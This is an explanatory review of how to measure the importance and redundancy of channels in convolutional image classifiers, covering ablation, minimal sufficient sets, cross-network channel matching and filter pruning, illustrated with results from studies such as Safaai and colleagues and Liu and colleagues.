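Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* that most scores of a channel's importance mix up how much information the channel carries about the task with whether other channels in its layer could replace it. They measured both in ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, training five copies of each on CIFAR-100.

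Their measure of a channel's task relevance uses the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. If ρ is the correlation, over many images, between the margin and the channel's average output, then

relevance = −½ log(1 − ρ²)

For two quantities that jointly follow a bell curve, this is exactly the mutual information between them. It is 0 when ρ is 0, 0.14 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.83 when ρ is 0.9, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. The channel's overlap with its peers, the other channels in its layer, uses the same expression:

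overlap = average over all peers j of −½ log(1 − ρⱼ²)

where ρⱼ is the correlation between the channel and peer j. A third measure, which they call input capture, is higher for channels whose output varies more over images and positions, compared with the median channel in the layer.

Before training, input capture and relevance had a rank correlation of about 0.7 within a layer. After training, the correlation averaged 0.012 over all three networks. Overlap was also almost unrelated to relevance. The result is less clear for ResNet-18, where a separate set of training runs ended with a correlation of 0.22 between input capture and relevance. Overall, a channel's relevance seems to be a very poor predictor of whether it has substitutes.

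Part of the reason may be that the relevance measure is unreliable. When Safaai and colleagues estimated relevance with a method that doesn't assume bell curves, the resulting channel rankings had correlations of only 0.015 to 0.103 with those from the first method. If two measures of the same property barely agree, a low correlation with some other property isn't very informative. However, the correlation stayed low when they replaced the margin with other quantities, such as the loss or the class labels.

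The margin is also a poor way to find channels that matter to one class. In a hypothetical network with 100 channels, each of which detects one class perfectly, no channel's activation would predict the margin if the margin were equally large, on average, for every class. All 100 channels would then have a relevance of zero, even though removing any one of them would make the network fail on its class. Safaai and colleagues measured a different property from the snow channel's relevance to ski resorts.

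Their ablation experiment is more direct. They removed 2,720 channels one at a time, without fine-tuning, and measured how much the loss rose. They then replaced each removed channel with a weighted sum of eight peers, with the weights fitted on training images to reproduce the channel as closely as possible. If removing a channel raises the loss by 0.010 and the replacement brings the rise down to 0.003, the replacement has undone 70% of the increase.

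Among channels whose removal raised the loss by more than 0.001, the stand-in helped in 84.3% of cases and recovered a median 68.7% of the damage. That threshold is low, since guessing among 100 classes gives a loss of about 4.6. But the stand-in did better where removal did more harm. With a threshold of 0.005, it helped in 89.9% of cases and recovered a median 79.9% of the damage.

The experiment shows that eight peers often hold most of the information a channel supplied, much like the result of Nanda and colleagues. It doesn't show that the network compensates by itself when a channel fails, because Safaai and colleagues fitted the stand-in and put it in the missing channel's place, with that channel's connections to the next layer. In the example with b = 100, a stand-in computed from the other copy would recover 100% of the damage, although the network by itself goes from 5 to −98.

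Some of the recovery may also not come from the peers. A weighted sum fitted on eight useless channels would be close to the missing channel's mean. If the removal set the channel to zero, restoring its mean could undo some of the damage by itself. Replacing each channel with its mean would be a good control. There is some reason to think the peers matter, since the stand-in recovered more damage when it matched the missing channel better, with a rank correlation of 0.423. The correlation was weaker among channels of similar relevance, at 0.218. Relevance and input capture didn't predict the recovery at all.

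A channel's replaceability is a weak predictor of how much damage its removal does. In a larger set of single-channel removals, input capture and overlap together explained less than 4% of the variation in damage within a layer. When Safaai and colleagues compared pairs of channels with the same input capture, removing the one with more overlap did less damage in 55.3% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. There were too many pairs for this difference to be luck, but it is far too small to show whether a particular channel is safe to remove.

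Overlap may do so poorly because it is an average over pairs, which can miss redundancy that involves many channels at once. The channel that is the sum of 100 others has an overlap of only 0.005 with each of them, although together they determine it completely. Using eight peers would also miss this, since the best weighted sum of eight of them accounts for just 8% of the channel's variance.

### Replaceability as a guide to pruning

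Replaceability looks more useful when many channels are removed at once. Safaai and colleagues removed between 10% and 95% of each network's channels, choosing them by different scores, then briefly fine-tuned the networks. They summarised each method by the accuracy it retained over a range of savings in computation. The best method based on replaceability beat the best based on relevance by 8.0 points on ResNet-18, 6.6 on VGG-16 and 10.1 on MobileNetV2. It also did better in all 11 other combinations of network and dataset they tried.

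These gaps probably overstate the value of replaceability a little, because on ResNet-18 and VGG-16 the winning method also used gradients and clusters of channels to decide where to prune. A simpler score, built mainly on input capture, beat the best relevance method by only 1.9 points on ResNet-18 and 4.9 on VGG-16, but by 10.0 on MobileNetV2.

A second comparison included simpler ways of choosing channels. Its numbers differ from those in the first because it covers a narrower range of savings. Higher numbers are better.

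| Channels chosen by | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best replaceability method | 0.669 | 0.483 | 0.420 |
| Best relevance method | 0.606 | 0.448 | 0.346 |
| Size of the channel's weights | 0.393 | 0.563 | 0.313 |
| Chance | 0.614 | 0.523 | 0.285 |

VGG-16 is the exception, because removing the channels with the smallest weights worked best there, and even removing channels at random beat the best replaceability method. On ResNet-18, random removal was slightly better than removing channels by relevance. Every network was fine-tuned after losing its channels, so the comparison partly measures how well the remaining channels can learn to compensate.

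Safaai and colleagues suggest why weight size does so well on VGG-16. How much a channel's output varies depends on the size of its weights and on how much the input varies in the direction the filter picks out. The second factor differs less from channel to channel in VGG-16 than in MobileNetV2, so weight size alone is a decent stand-in for input capture. But in their own figures, it differs even less in ResNet-18, where weight size was a very poor guide, so there must be some other reason weight size does well on VGG-16.

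The study is a preprint, and most of its evidence comes from small photographs and fairly old networks. In ConvNeXt, a more modern convolutional network, replaceability was again a better guide to pruning than relevance, but input capture and relevance were more strongly correlated, at 0.154. The measures of information are exact only for normally distributed variables with linear relations. Safaai and colleagues looked for substitutes only within the same layer, so they would miss later layers making up for a lost channel.

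Another limitation is that each channel's output was recorded before batch normalisation and the ReLU. At that point, two opposite filters have a correlation of −1 and count as perfect substitutes, although after the ReLU neither channel can replace the other. Input capture can also change when someone rescales a filter and adjusts the batch normalisation to match, even though the network's output stays the same. Rescaling doesn't affect the correlations in the formulas for relevance and overlap.

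A small training experiment suggests that networks don't need much of the overlap between their channels. Safaai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with a penalty on this overlap, which lowered its average by 67%. Accuracy was 77.5%, compared with 77.4% without the penalty. They trained only one network at each setting, so the 0.1-point difference isn't evidence of a gain, but a large loss would have been visible. Ordinary training may produce correlated channels that the task doesn't require.

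### Early layers and late layers

Bonet and colleagues measured overlap between channels in a way that doesn't depend on linear relations. They trained a small network with six convolutional layers of 16 channels each on CIFAR-10. For each of 1,000 training images, they found the other images most similar to it according to one channel alone, leaving out any image that lay behind a closer one in much the same direction. Two channels overlap if the neighbours found this way are the same for both.

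For one image, for example, two channels of the last layer shared three neighbours, and their other neighbours were also mostly vehicles or pictures with light or blue backgrounds. A third channel's neighbours were entirely different images, which didn't show vehicles. A few channels accounted for most of the overlap in that layer, while others had little in common with the rest.

Overlap was high in the early layers and lowest in the last one. More dropout reduced the overlap in the layers between the first and the last. Nanda and colleagues found that dropout had almost no effect on diffused redundancy, but they tested much larger networks and only looked at dropout in the layer before the output. Bonet and colleagues found that networks with more overlap in the last layer tended to make fewer errors on new images, so overlap isn't simply wasted capacity.

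In a related result, Safaai and colleagues found that predicting a channel's output takes more of its peers in deep layers than near the input. For each channel, they looked for the smallest group of peers that could predict its output almost as well as all its peers together. Near the input, one peer was enough for 28% to 48% of the channels. In the deepest layers, 67% to 78% of the channels needed ten or more, where the search stopped.

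The paper describes the early channels as having a near-duplicate, but its test doesn't quite establish this. The test measures whether one peer predicts at least 95% of what all the peers together can predict. If all the peers together account for only 20% of a channel's variance, a single peer that accounts for 19% passes, even though it is far from a duplicate. Opposite filters would also pass. The change with depth seems real, since the average size of the group rose steadily from about 1.5 to between 7 and 8, but there are probably fewer true duplicates than these percentages suggest.

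This may explain why studies disagree about where channels are easiest to replace. Chen and colleagues pointed to the early layers and Amjad and colleagues to the later ones, while Casper and colleagues saw no consistent relation between depth and either of their two counts. Overlap between pairs of channels seems to fall with depth, but linear redundancy doesn't have to, because a channel that resembles no other single channel can still be a weighted sum of many.

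Researchers usually look for object and scene detectors in the late layers, where a channel is unlikely to have one clear substitute that they could find by removing channels in pairs. If anything in the layer can replace the channel, it is probably a combination of ten or more others.

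## Could a different set of channels explain the same behaviour?

If other channels can make up for a removed one, several different sets of channels may each be enough for the same behaviour. Bau and colleagues tested only one set of 20 for ski resorts. The layer they took it from has about 4 × 10³⁵ sets of that size, so nobody can test them all. The evidence comes from theory, small networks and comparisons between networks.

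### Minimal sufficient sets

A minimal sufficient set for a behaviour is a set of channels that preserves the behaviour on its own and contains no smaller set that also does. Without the second condition, anyone could turn one explanation into many by adding useless channels.

When either of two channels is enough to produce the output, as in the earlier example min(1, h₁ + h₂), each channel alone is a minimal sufficient set. Neither is necessary, and because they are interchangeable, we have no reason to call one rather than the other the explanation. When the output needs both channels, the pair is the only minimal sufficient set.

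Real networks probably contain both channels that a behaviour cannot do without and channels that can replace each other. Suppose that recognising ski resorts requires a snow channel S and at least one of two mountain channels, M₁ and M₂. The minimal sufficient sets are {S, M₁} and {S, M₂}. Removing either set destroys the behaviour because it removes S. Both sets therefore pass the tests of necessity and sufficiency, and a researcher who found one would have no sign that the other existed.

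Removing channels one at a time would find only S, the channel that the two sets share. In general, as long as adding channels never breaks the behaviour, this method finds only the channels that belong to every minimal set. If the layer still works without a channel, some minimal set leaves that channel out, and if the layer fails without it, every minimal set must include it. The minimal sets may have no channel in common, in which case the method finds nothing.

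The 20 ski-resort channels could have alternatives of this kind. The other 492 channels weren't enough on their own, so a smaller set chosen from them probably wouldn't be either. (It could be, because adding channels can hurt performance, as Zhao and Zhang's experiment with hognose snakes suggests.) But a set that keeps 12 of the 20 and replaces the other eight might work just as well.

Counts of alternatives come from other kinds of network. Méloux and colleagues found 85 working parts in a fully connected network with only six hidden neurons. Six neurons have just 64 subsets, so some of the 85 must contain the same neurons and differ only in their connections. We can infer little from this small network about how many sets of channels would explain one class in VGG-16.

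### Two causes, each of them enough

Philosophers call this problem overdetermination, when an effect has two or more causes and each would have been enough. In an example by Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and the rocks shatter it. According to David Lewis's 1973 theory, an event depends on a cause if it happens with the cause and would not have happened without it. The bottle would have shattered without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so the shattering depends on neither. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that ablation has the same problem because it tests for this kind of dependence.

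Mueller distinguishes overdetermination from preemption, in which one cause keeps the other from acting. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's doesn't break the bottle, but it would have if Suzy hadn't thrown hers. Language models contain backup components that work like this. According to Mueller, ablation finds the first cause but misses the backup until someone has removed the first cause.

This is too optimistic about the first cause. In the earlier example, channel A keeps channel B silent. Removing A switches B on, so the output A + B stays at 2 and ablation finds neither channel. If B computed ReLU(1 − A) instead of ReLU(2 − 2A), removing A would lower the output from 2 to 1. Ablation thus finds the first cause only if the backup is imperfect, and even then it underestimates the effect.

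It isn't clear how common strict overdetermination is. Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model. Mueller also notes that causes often add up, in which case each has a measurable effect. But researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds a threshold. If 20 channels contribute 5% each and the threshold is 10%, the explanation leaves out all 20.

Mueller suggests several remedies. Experimenters can remove components in combination, using a greedy search when there are too many combinations to try. They can also remove the components they have already found and check which others then become important, or switch components on as well as off. If h₁ and h₂ are both 0 on an image, switching on h₁ alone raises min(1, h₁ + h₂) from 0 to 1, which reveals a cause that removing one channel at a time misses. But switching on h₁ alone leaves ReLU(h₁ + h₂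 − 1) at 0, so experimenters also need removal tests to find channels that only work together.

Another option is to turn off the known backups while testing a channel. With h₂ off, removing h₁ lowers min(1, h₁ + h₂) from 1 to 0. This shows what h₁ can do, but the experimenter has to know already which channels are backups, and the result describes a network with some of its channels missing.

Reporting all the minimal sets is the most accurate answer, but the list can be far too long to be useful. If a behaviour needs 20 features and each has two interchangeable channels, there are 2²⁰ minimal sets, or about a million.

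The union of the minimal sets is shorter to report and is unique by definition. In the ski-resort example, it is {S, M₁, M₂}, which doesn't show that the network can do without M₁ but not without S. Also reporting the channels that all the sets share, here just S, would show this. It still wouldn't distinguish a behaviour that needs any one of three channels from one that needs any two of them, because in both cases the union is all three channels and no channel is in every set.

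### The cost of finding every set

Finding minimal sets is hard even for a computer. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that, for networks made of fully connected layers, deciding whether a sufficient set below a given size exists is NP-complete, even for a single input. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case. Requiring the set to work for all inputs makes the problem harder still, and making the network shallower doesn't remove the difficulty. Counting the minimal sufficient sets is also intractable, so there may be no practical way to find out how many alternatives an explanation has.

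These proofs carry over to convolutional networks, because a fully connected network is a convolutional one that processes single-pixel images. However, the proofs concern the worst case, and training may never produce worst-case networks. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier, but they think the evidence so far is against this.

A much weaker kind of minimality is easy to achieve. Suppose an experimenter removes the 512 channels of a layer in a fixed order. The network shows the behaviour at the start but not at the end, so at some point removing one more channel breaks it. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in nine tests. The channels left just before that point are sufficient for the behaviour, and the next channel in the order is indispensable to that set. Adolfi and colleagues call this set quasi-minimal. Its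 other channels may be superfluous, and they suggest that at least one popular search method often finds sets of this kind.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate stronger kinds of minimality with a small example. A network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It has six components:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

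The expression a ⊕ b equals 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1, and 0 otherwise, so two equal values cancel out. The output is v₁ ⊕ v₂ ⊕ … ⊕ v₆, which equals x₂.

The set {v₁, v₂, v₃} also computes x₂, and removing any one of its components breaks it. But it isn't minimal, because v₁ is enough by itself once both v₂ and v₃ are removed. A search that removes one component at a time would therefore stop too early. The network has five minimal sets: {v₁}, and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. The pairs compute x₂ differently, by cancelling out x₁. {v₁} is the simplest explanation because it is the smallest set, but that doesn't make it a truer account of what the network does.

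Hadad and colleagues prove that a greedy search avoids this problem if adding components never breaks the behaviour. To guarantee that adding components is safe, they use a technical condition on the network's activations and a stricter test of sufficiency, in which the set must preserve the output for a whole range of values in the removed channels, not only when they are zero. Adding a channel to the set then only restores its true value, which was already in the allowed range. A single greedy pass therefore ends at a minimal set, although trying the channels in another order may lead to a different one.

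Other experiments, on small convolutional networks, used a program that can prove statements about a network's output over a continuous range of inputs. In one test on CIFAR-10, a set of filters had to keep the output within a tolerance for every image in a small neighbourhood of the original ones. An ordinary search that checked only sampled images took 0.23 seconds and found sets averaging 16.5 filters, but only 46.5% of the sets passed. The search with proofs took about 50 minutes and found sets averaging 19.2 filters, all of which passed.

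A second test varied the removed filters' activations instead of the image. Of the CIFAR-10 sets that worked with the removed filters set to zero, only 46.4% worked over the whole range of activations. Of the sets found with mean values, 33.3% did. Whether a set counts as sufficient can therefore depend on the replacement value, as can the damage from an ablation.

Hadad and colleagues also calculated a lower bound on the size of a sufficient set. In the ski-resort example, removing {S} breaks the behaviour, and so does removing {M₁, M₂}. Every sufficient set must contain at least one channel from each of these, so it needs at least two channels. In some of their runs, the greedy search found a set as small as the lower bound, which proves that no smaller one exists. There can still be other sufficient sets of the same size, as with {S, M₁} and {S, M₂} in the ski-resort example.

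### Do separately trained networks learn the same channels?

Researchers can also compare networks that have the same architecture but were trained from different random weights. Each network's channels are numbered arbitrarily, so researchers have to match them by what they respond to.

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four AlexNets on ImageNet to almost the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. For each channel in one network, they looked for the channel in the same layer of another network whose activation correlated most strongly with it over all validation images and positions. The table shows how many channels had no good match.

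| Convolutional layer | Channels | Share with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

Even a correlation of 0.5 is a loose match, since one channel then explains only a quarter of the other's variance. Some channels had nearly perfect counterparts, but most channels in the later layers had none.

A channel with no single match in another network may still correspond to several channels together. For example, one network might use six channels for faces where another uses five. Li and colleagues therefore predicted each channel from a weighted sum of the other network's channels, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the second layer, 2.5 channels on average predicted a channel almost as well as the whole layer did. In the first layer, the predictions used 4.7 channels on average and lost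 somewhat more accuracy.

Li and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the same small groups of directions but not the same individual channels within them. Their evidence comes mainly from the first two layers. In the later layers, where researchers usually look for object detectors, even predictions from the whole layer were poor, and they couldn't explain why.

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looks for units that very different networks share. It covers eight vision models, including convolutional classifiers, vision transformers and image generators. The method creates 1,600 images with a generator, runs them through the other networks, and correlates the activations of units across the networks. It keeps a pair of units only if each is among the other's five best matches. A unit counts as shared only if it has a partner in every network compared. This typically yields about 50 concepts,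 such as contours, colours and parts of objects. Several units in the same generator can express one concept, and the method groups these "synonyms" together.

Fifty concepts are few for networks of this size, since ResNet-50 alone has 22,720 channels after its ReLUs. The rule is strict in dropping any unit that lacks a match in even one network, but it sets no minimum correlation, so some matches could be weak. Adding the matches as a guide when a generator reconstructed 5,000 photographs improved the signal-to-noise ratio from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels, so they seem to carry useful information. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives examples of matched units in vision transformers and in language models with up to 14 billion parameters, so these matches aren't limited to convolutional networks.

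### Are single channels better than other directions?

If networks share only directions in activation space, and not individual channels, matches between single channels might be no better than matches between arbitrary mixtures of channels. A rotation can test this by replacing a layer's channels with the same number of mixtures, at right angles to one another, which leaves all distances between images unchanged. Suppose two networks have the same channels a and b, which are independent and have equal variance. Each channel has a correlation of 1 with its counterpart. Rotating the second network's channels by 45° turns them into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. No information is lost, but the best correlation between single channels falls to 0.71.

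According to *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), Khosla and colleagues found that the original axes of networks that process images or sound, and of sensory areas of the brain, match across systems reliably better than randomly rotated ones. The paper reports that the axes of language models also carry information that a comparison based only on distances would miss, but match less well than they would after the best possible rotation.

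Random rotations are a weak baseline, though. In a layer of 512 independent channels, a randomly rotated axis would rarely correlate above 0.2 with any single channel. The original channels can have much higher correlations than this and still be far from matching one-to-one, so Khosla and colleagues' result is compatible with the many unmatched channels in AlexNet.

Two recent papers offer different reasons why channels might be special. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) attributes this to activation functions, such as the ReLU, that act on each channel separately. When new activation functions favoured other directions, the activations clustered around those directions instead. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) attributes shared axes to the constraints of the task. Both could be right, since the activation function may determine which directions are special and the task may determine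 which features they carry. Neither explanation guarantees that a feature will have its own channel, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) notes that features often don't line up with single units even when conditions favour it.

Evidence for shared directions is easier to find. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions from vision networks with different designs, tasks and training data, and found a set that the networks share. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions hardly changed its similarity to human brain scans. But this similarity doesn't measure how well a network recognises a particular class, so those dimensions may not be enough to identify a ski resort.

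### Does an explanation have to hold for other networks?

An explanation of one trained network need not hold for another. Bau and colleagues studied a particular VGG-16, and anyone who wants to monitor or edit that network needs to know about its channels, whatever a second network has learned. Differences between networks also don't show that either one contains several sufficient sets, because each could have exactly one. Testing whether the ski-resort set is unique would require looking for overlapping sets in the same layer of the same network.

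General claims need evidence from more than one network, however. To claim that networks usually recognise ski resorts by detecting snow, mountains, houses and trees, someone would have to train several more, rank their channels by ablation, and check whether the top channels detect the same things, though they wouldn't have to match one to one. In a related test, Zhou and colleagues used some AlexNets to learn how a channel's selectivity relates to the damage from ablating it, then predicted the worst-hit classes in other AlexNets. They had some success, so the relation partly carries over to new networks, even if individual channels often don't.

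An explanation may also stop being true of the same network after further training. Even brief retraining allowed Meyes and colleagues' VGG-19 to work without channels it had depended on.

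## What does pruning show about redundant channels?

Engineers often prune a network, removing some of its channels and retraining the rest, because a smaller network runs faster and uses less power. They have removed more than a third of a network's channels this way with almost no loss of accuracy. But they usually measure accuracy after retraining, so they can remove a channel with little loss even if the original network relied on it.

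### Score, remove, fine-tune, repeat

Most pruning methods follow the same four steps. Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016) used the score below in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*.

1. Score each filter by adding up the sizes of its weights: sⱼ = Σₖ Σᵤ |wⱼₖ(u)|.
2. Remove the filters with the lowest scores, along with their channels and the weights that the next layer applies to those channels.
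3. Fine-tune the smaller network.
4. Repeat until the network is small enough or loses too much accuracy.

This score is used because a filter with small weights tends to produce weak activations. However, batch normalisation can rescale a weak channel to be as strong as the others before it reaches the next layer.

Removing channels saves computation in two layers at once. A layer with n input channels, m output channels, k×k filters and an output grid of h×w positions needs n · m · k² · h · w multiplications. Halving the channels in two successive layers halves both n and m for the later layer, so it needs a quarter of the multiplications.

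Other methods remove individual weights by setting them to zero. A channel remains unless they remove every weight in its filter. Each filter in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 4,608 weights, so it would still have about 460 after losing 90% of them. A network can therefore lose most of its weights and keep all its channels, so results about weights don't automatically apply to channels.

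In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) scored channels with a squared version of the Taylor score. They removed 100 filters at a time, fine-tuned the network on 30 batches of images, and scored the remaining filters again. The table shows some results from both studies.

| Network and images | Study | Computation saved | Error before | Error after fine-tuning |
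|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Li, Kadav and colleagues | 34% | 6.75% | 6.60% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | Li, Kadav and colleagues | 39% | 6.47% | 6.70% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | Li, Kadav and colleagues | 24% | 26.77% | 27.83% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | Molchanov and colleagues | 40% | 22.63% | 22.65% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Molchanov and colleagues | 67% | 23.82% | 28.31% |

Pruning removed 37% of VGG-16's convolutional channels. Both studies report the best accuracy reached at any point during fine-tuning, which slightly overstates the pruned networks' accuracy. Even so, accuracy falls very little until the networks are heavily pruned.

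### Idle, covered or rebuilt?

Suppose that an engineer removes channel h₁, fine-tunes the network, and finds that it is as accurate as before. There are at least three possible reasons:

- The channel was *idle*, so the output never depended on it.
- Its peers *covered* for it, because they were already doing the same job.
- Fine-tuning *rebuilt* its function in other channels, which didn't do that job before.

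A network with two channels that always have the same value can illustrate all three. If the output is y = h₂, then h₁ is idle. If y = min(1, h₁ + h₂), then h₂ compensates when h₁ is removed. If y = h₁, the network does not use h₂, but it can learn to once h₁ is removed. The table shows what happens on an image where both channels equal 1.

| Role of h₁ | Remove h₁ | Remove h₁ when h₂ is already gone | Remove h₁, then fine-tune |
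|---|---|---|---|
| Idle: y = h₂ | No damage | No further damage | No damage |
| Covered: y = min(1, h₁ + h₂) | No damage | Damage | No damage |
| Rebuilt: y = h₁ | Damage | Damage | No damage |

A network may keep its accuracy after a channel is pruned and the network is fine-tuned because the channel was idle, because other channels already covered its function, or because fine-tuning rebuilt that function. Accuracy after fine-tuning is the same in all three cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Measuring accuracy before fine-tuning separates a rebuilt channel from the other two, and removing the channel together with its peers separates a covered channel from an idle one.

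A channel with a constant activation carries no information about the image, but setting it to zero can still damage the network, as with the neurons that Yavuz studied. Fine-tuning can repair this damage by adjusting the next layer's biases, so damage that disappears with fine-tuning doesn't prove that the channel did anything specific.

### Accuracy before fine-tuning

In the VGG-16 that Li, Kadav and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, each 512-channel layer could lose at least 60% of its filters without retraining or a drop in accuracy. Judging by average accuracy, the removed channels must have been idle or covered by other channels. With retraining, almost 90% of the filters could be removed, so it probably rebuilt the function of some of the additional filters removed.

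This network had an unusual amount of spare capacity, because its designers built it to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has only ten. Li, Kadav and colleagues also point out that these layers work on grids of only 4×4 or 2×2 positions, where convolution may be of little use. For this test they pruned one layer at a time, which does less damage than pruning all of them.

Pruning can do much more damage to networks with less spare capacity. Li, Adamczewski and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, report that cutting 30% of the computation of MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, can raise its error on ImageNet to 90%. After fine-tuning, networks pruned by about this much had errors of around 32%, compared with 28% for the original. The removed channels can't all have been idle or covered, since the network hardly worked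 without them. But some of the damage may be spoofing, because removing channels in many layers at once gives the later layers inputs they never received in training.

If other channels make up for the loss of a pruned channel, they should become more important once it is gone. Molchanov and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18 without fine-tuning, scoring the channels' importance either once at the start or again after every round. Scoring them only once led to much worse results. If the discarded channels had all contributed nothing, removing them would have left the other scores unchanged, and scoring again would have made no difference. *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network* (2017) reports a similar effect, in which removing one apparently irrelevant neuron changed how much the remaining ones contributed.

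Scoring the filters again also helped when the network was fine-tuned. When Molchanov and colleagues removed 10,000 filters from a ResNet-101 in a single step and then fine-tuned it, its error was 0.7 points higher than when they removed filters gradually.

### Choosing channels at random

Removing channels at random can work about as well as using a score to choose them. It should work much less well if pruning succeeds because the channels chosen by a score are idle. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Recovering from Random Pruning*. They removed half the filters in every convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, starting from the last layer and fine-tuning after each one. The original network's accuracy was 69%. After a final round of fine-tuning on all the training images, accuracy was 67.0% when they removed filters at random and 67.6% when they removed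 those with the smallest weights. With five other scores, it was between 66.3% and 67.1%.

The result was similar for ResNet-50, which had an accuracy of 74.5% before pruning. After half the filters were removed from 16 of its layers and it was fine-tuned on a tenth of the training images, its accuracy was 68.3% when the removed filters were chosen at random and 67.7% when they were the smallest ones.

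Random pruning almost certainly removes channels that the network was using. Suppose a class depends on 20 of a layer's 512 channels, as ski resorts did in Bau and colleagues' network. Pruning a random half of the layer would remove about ten of the 20, and the chance of removing none is less than one in a million. The same would be true of most other classes. Since accuracy recovered almost completely, the remaining channels must have compensated for the missing ones or learned to replace them.

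This learning is fast. With a tenth of the training images, almost all of Mittal and colleagues' pruned VGG-16 networks reached their best accuracy after two passes through the data. The learning is also consistent with diffused redundancy, since a random half of a layer often contains most of the information a new classifier needs.

However, the near-tie between random and scored pruning could also mean that the scores were poor. Mittal and colleagues didn't test the Taylor score. Molchanov and colleagues tested it on a small network without fine-tuning, and it did almost as well as testing every possible removal at each step. Removing the filters with the smallest weights was as bad as removing filters at random. In their ResNet-20 experiments, which included fine-tuning, random choice and weight size also gave the worst results. But Li, Kadav and colleagues found that weight size beat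 random choice in most layers of VGG-16. So the choice of channels can matter, but how much depends on the network, the score and the amount of fine-tuning.

Li, Adamczewski and colleagues compared six scores for choosing which channels to remove, under the same conditions. In their method, which they call random pruning, the number of channels removed from each layer was random, but a score decided which ones. For each score, they tried 100 random sets of these numbers, briefly fine-tuned the five most promising networks, and then fine-tuned the best one for longer.

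The scores led to very similar results. With about 30% less computation, ResNet-50 had errors between 24.3% and 24.8%, compared with 23.9% for the original. The length of fine-tuning made a bigger difference than the choice of score. In another test on ResNet-50, fine-tuning for 100 passes through the training images instead of 25 lowered the error by 0.75 points.

One of the six scores removes the filters that most resemble others in their layer, on the theory that the remaining filters can replace them. It gave the lowest error of the six on a ResNet-18 with half its computation removed, but the highest on VGG-16, so similar filters are not reliably the safest to remove. The comparison may understate the differences between scores, because picking the best of 100 networks gives even a poor score many chances to produce a good one.

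Researchers haven't settled which channels to remove, even with newer methods. In a 2026 comparison by Safaai and colleagues, no method was best on all three networks tested.

### The same shape with new weights

In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) kept the shape of a pruned network, meaning the number of channels in each layer, but discarded all of its weights. They then trained a network of this shape from random starting values. In the table, training the new network took about as much computation as training the original large one, or somewhat less in a few cases.

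| Network and images | Accuracy before pruning | Pruned and fine-tuned | Same shape, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.63% | 93.41% | 93.78% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 93.14% | 92.67% | 93.05% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 73.31% | 72.29% | 72.91% |
| VGG-11, ImageNet | 70.84% | 68.62% | 71.18% |

The new networks did slightly better than the pruned ones in all four cases. Liu and colleagues found similar results for the other methods they tested that remove whole channels or larger parts. They conclude that the "important" weights kept by pruning are typically not useful to the smaller network, and that the smaller network's shape matters more.

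Li, Kadav and colleagues had found two years earlier that a pruned network did worse when trained from scratch than when fine-tuned. Their pruned ResNet-56 had an error of 8.69% when trained from scratch, compared with 6.94% when fine-tuned. Liu and colleagues trained the same shape from scratch and got an error of 6.95%. They suggest that earlier studies may have chosen their training settings less carefully or given the small networks too little training.

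Molchanov and colleagues offer VGG-11 as a counterexample. Their pruned network had an error of 29.35%, compared with 30.00% for training from scratch. But the 30.00% comes from a shorter training run by Liu and colleagues. The longer run in the table has an error of 28.82%, lower than the pruned network's. *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) makes a broader objection, reporting that several newer methods, which adjust the weights and choose what to prune at the same time, do beat training from scratch.

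There is also an exception for pruning single weights. After Liu and colleagues removed 60% of the convolutional weights of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, fine-tuning gave an accuracy of 76.1%, while training the remaining connections from scratch gave 74.9%, so keeping the surviving weights' trained values helped in this case.

The number of channels a layer keeps after pruning seems fairly stable across runs. Liu and colleagues removed 60% of VGG-16's channels with a method that compares channels across all layers. Over five runs, the fourth layer always kept all 128 of its channels, while the eleventh kept about 48 out of 512, with a standard deviation of 2.9. These counts show roughly how many channels each layer needed, but not whether the remaining channels did the same things in every run.

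Surviving pruning doesn't show that a channel matters more than the ones removed. Ranking the channels by a different score would have kept different ones, and the network would often have been about as accurate after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also changes the surviving channels, so they may not detect the same things they did in the original network.

The surviving channels may still have been important in the original network. Training from scratch shows what another network can learn, and it took at least 90 passes through ImageNet, compared with 20 for fine-tuning, so the inherited weights do seem to give the network a useful start. To find out whether the surviving channels produced a behaviour in the original network, one would have to test whether they are sufficient for it *before* any fine-tuning.

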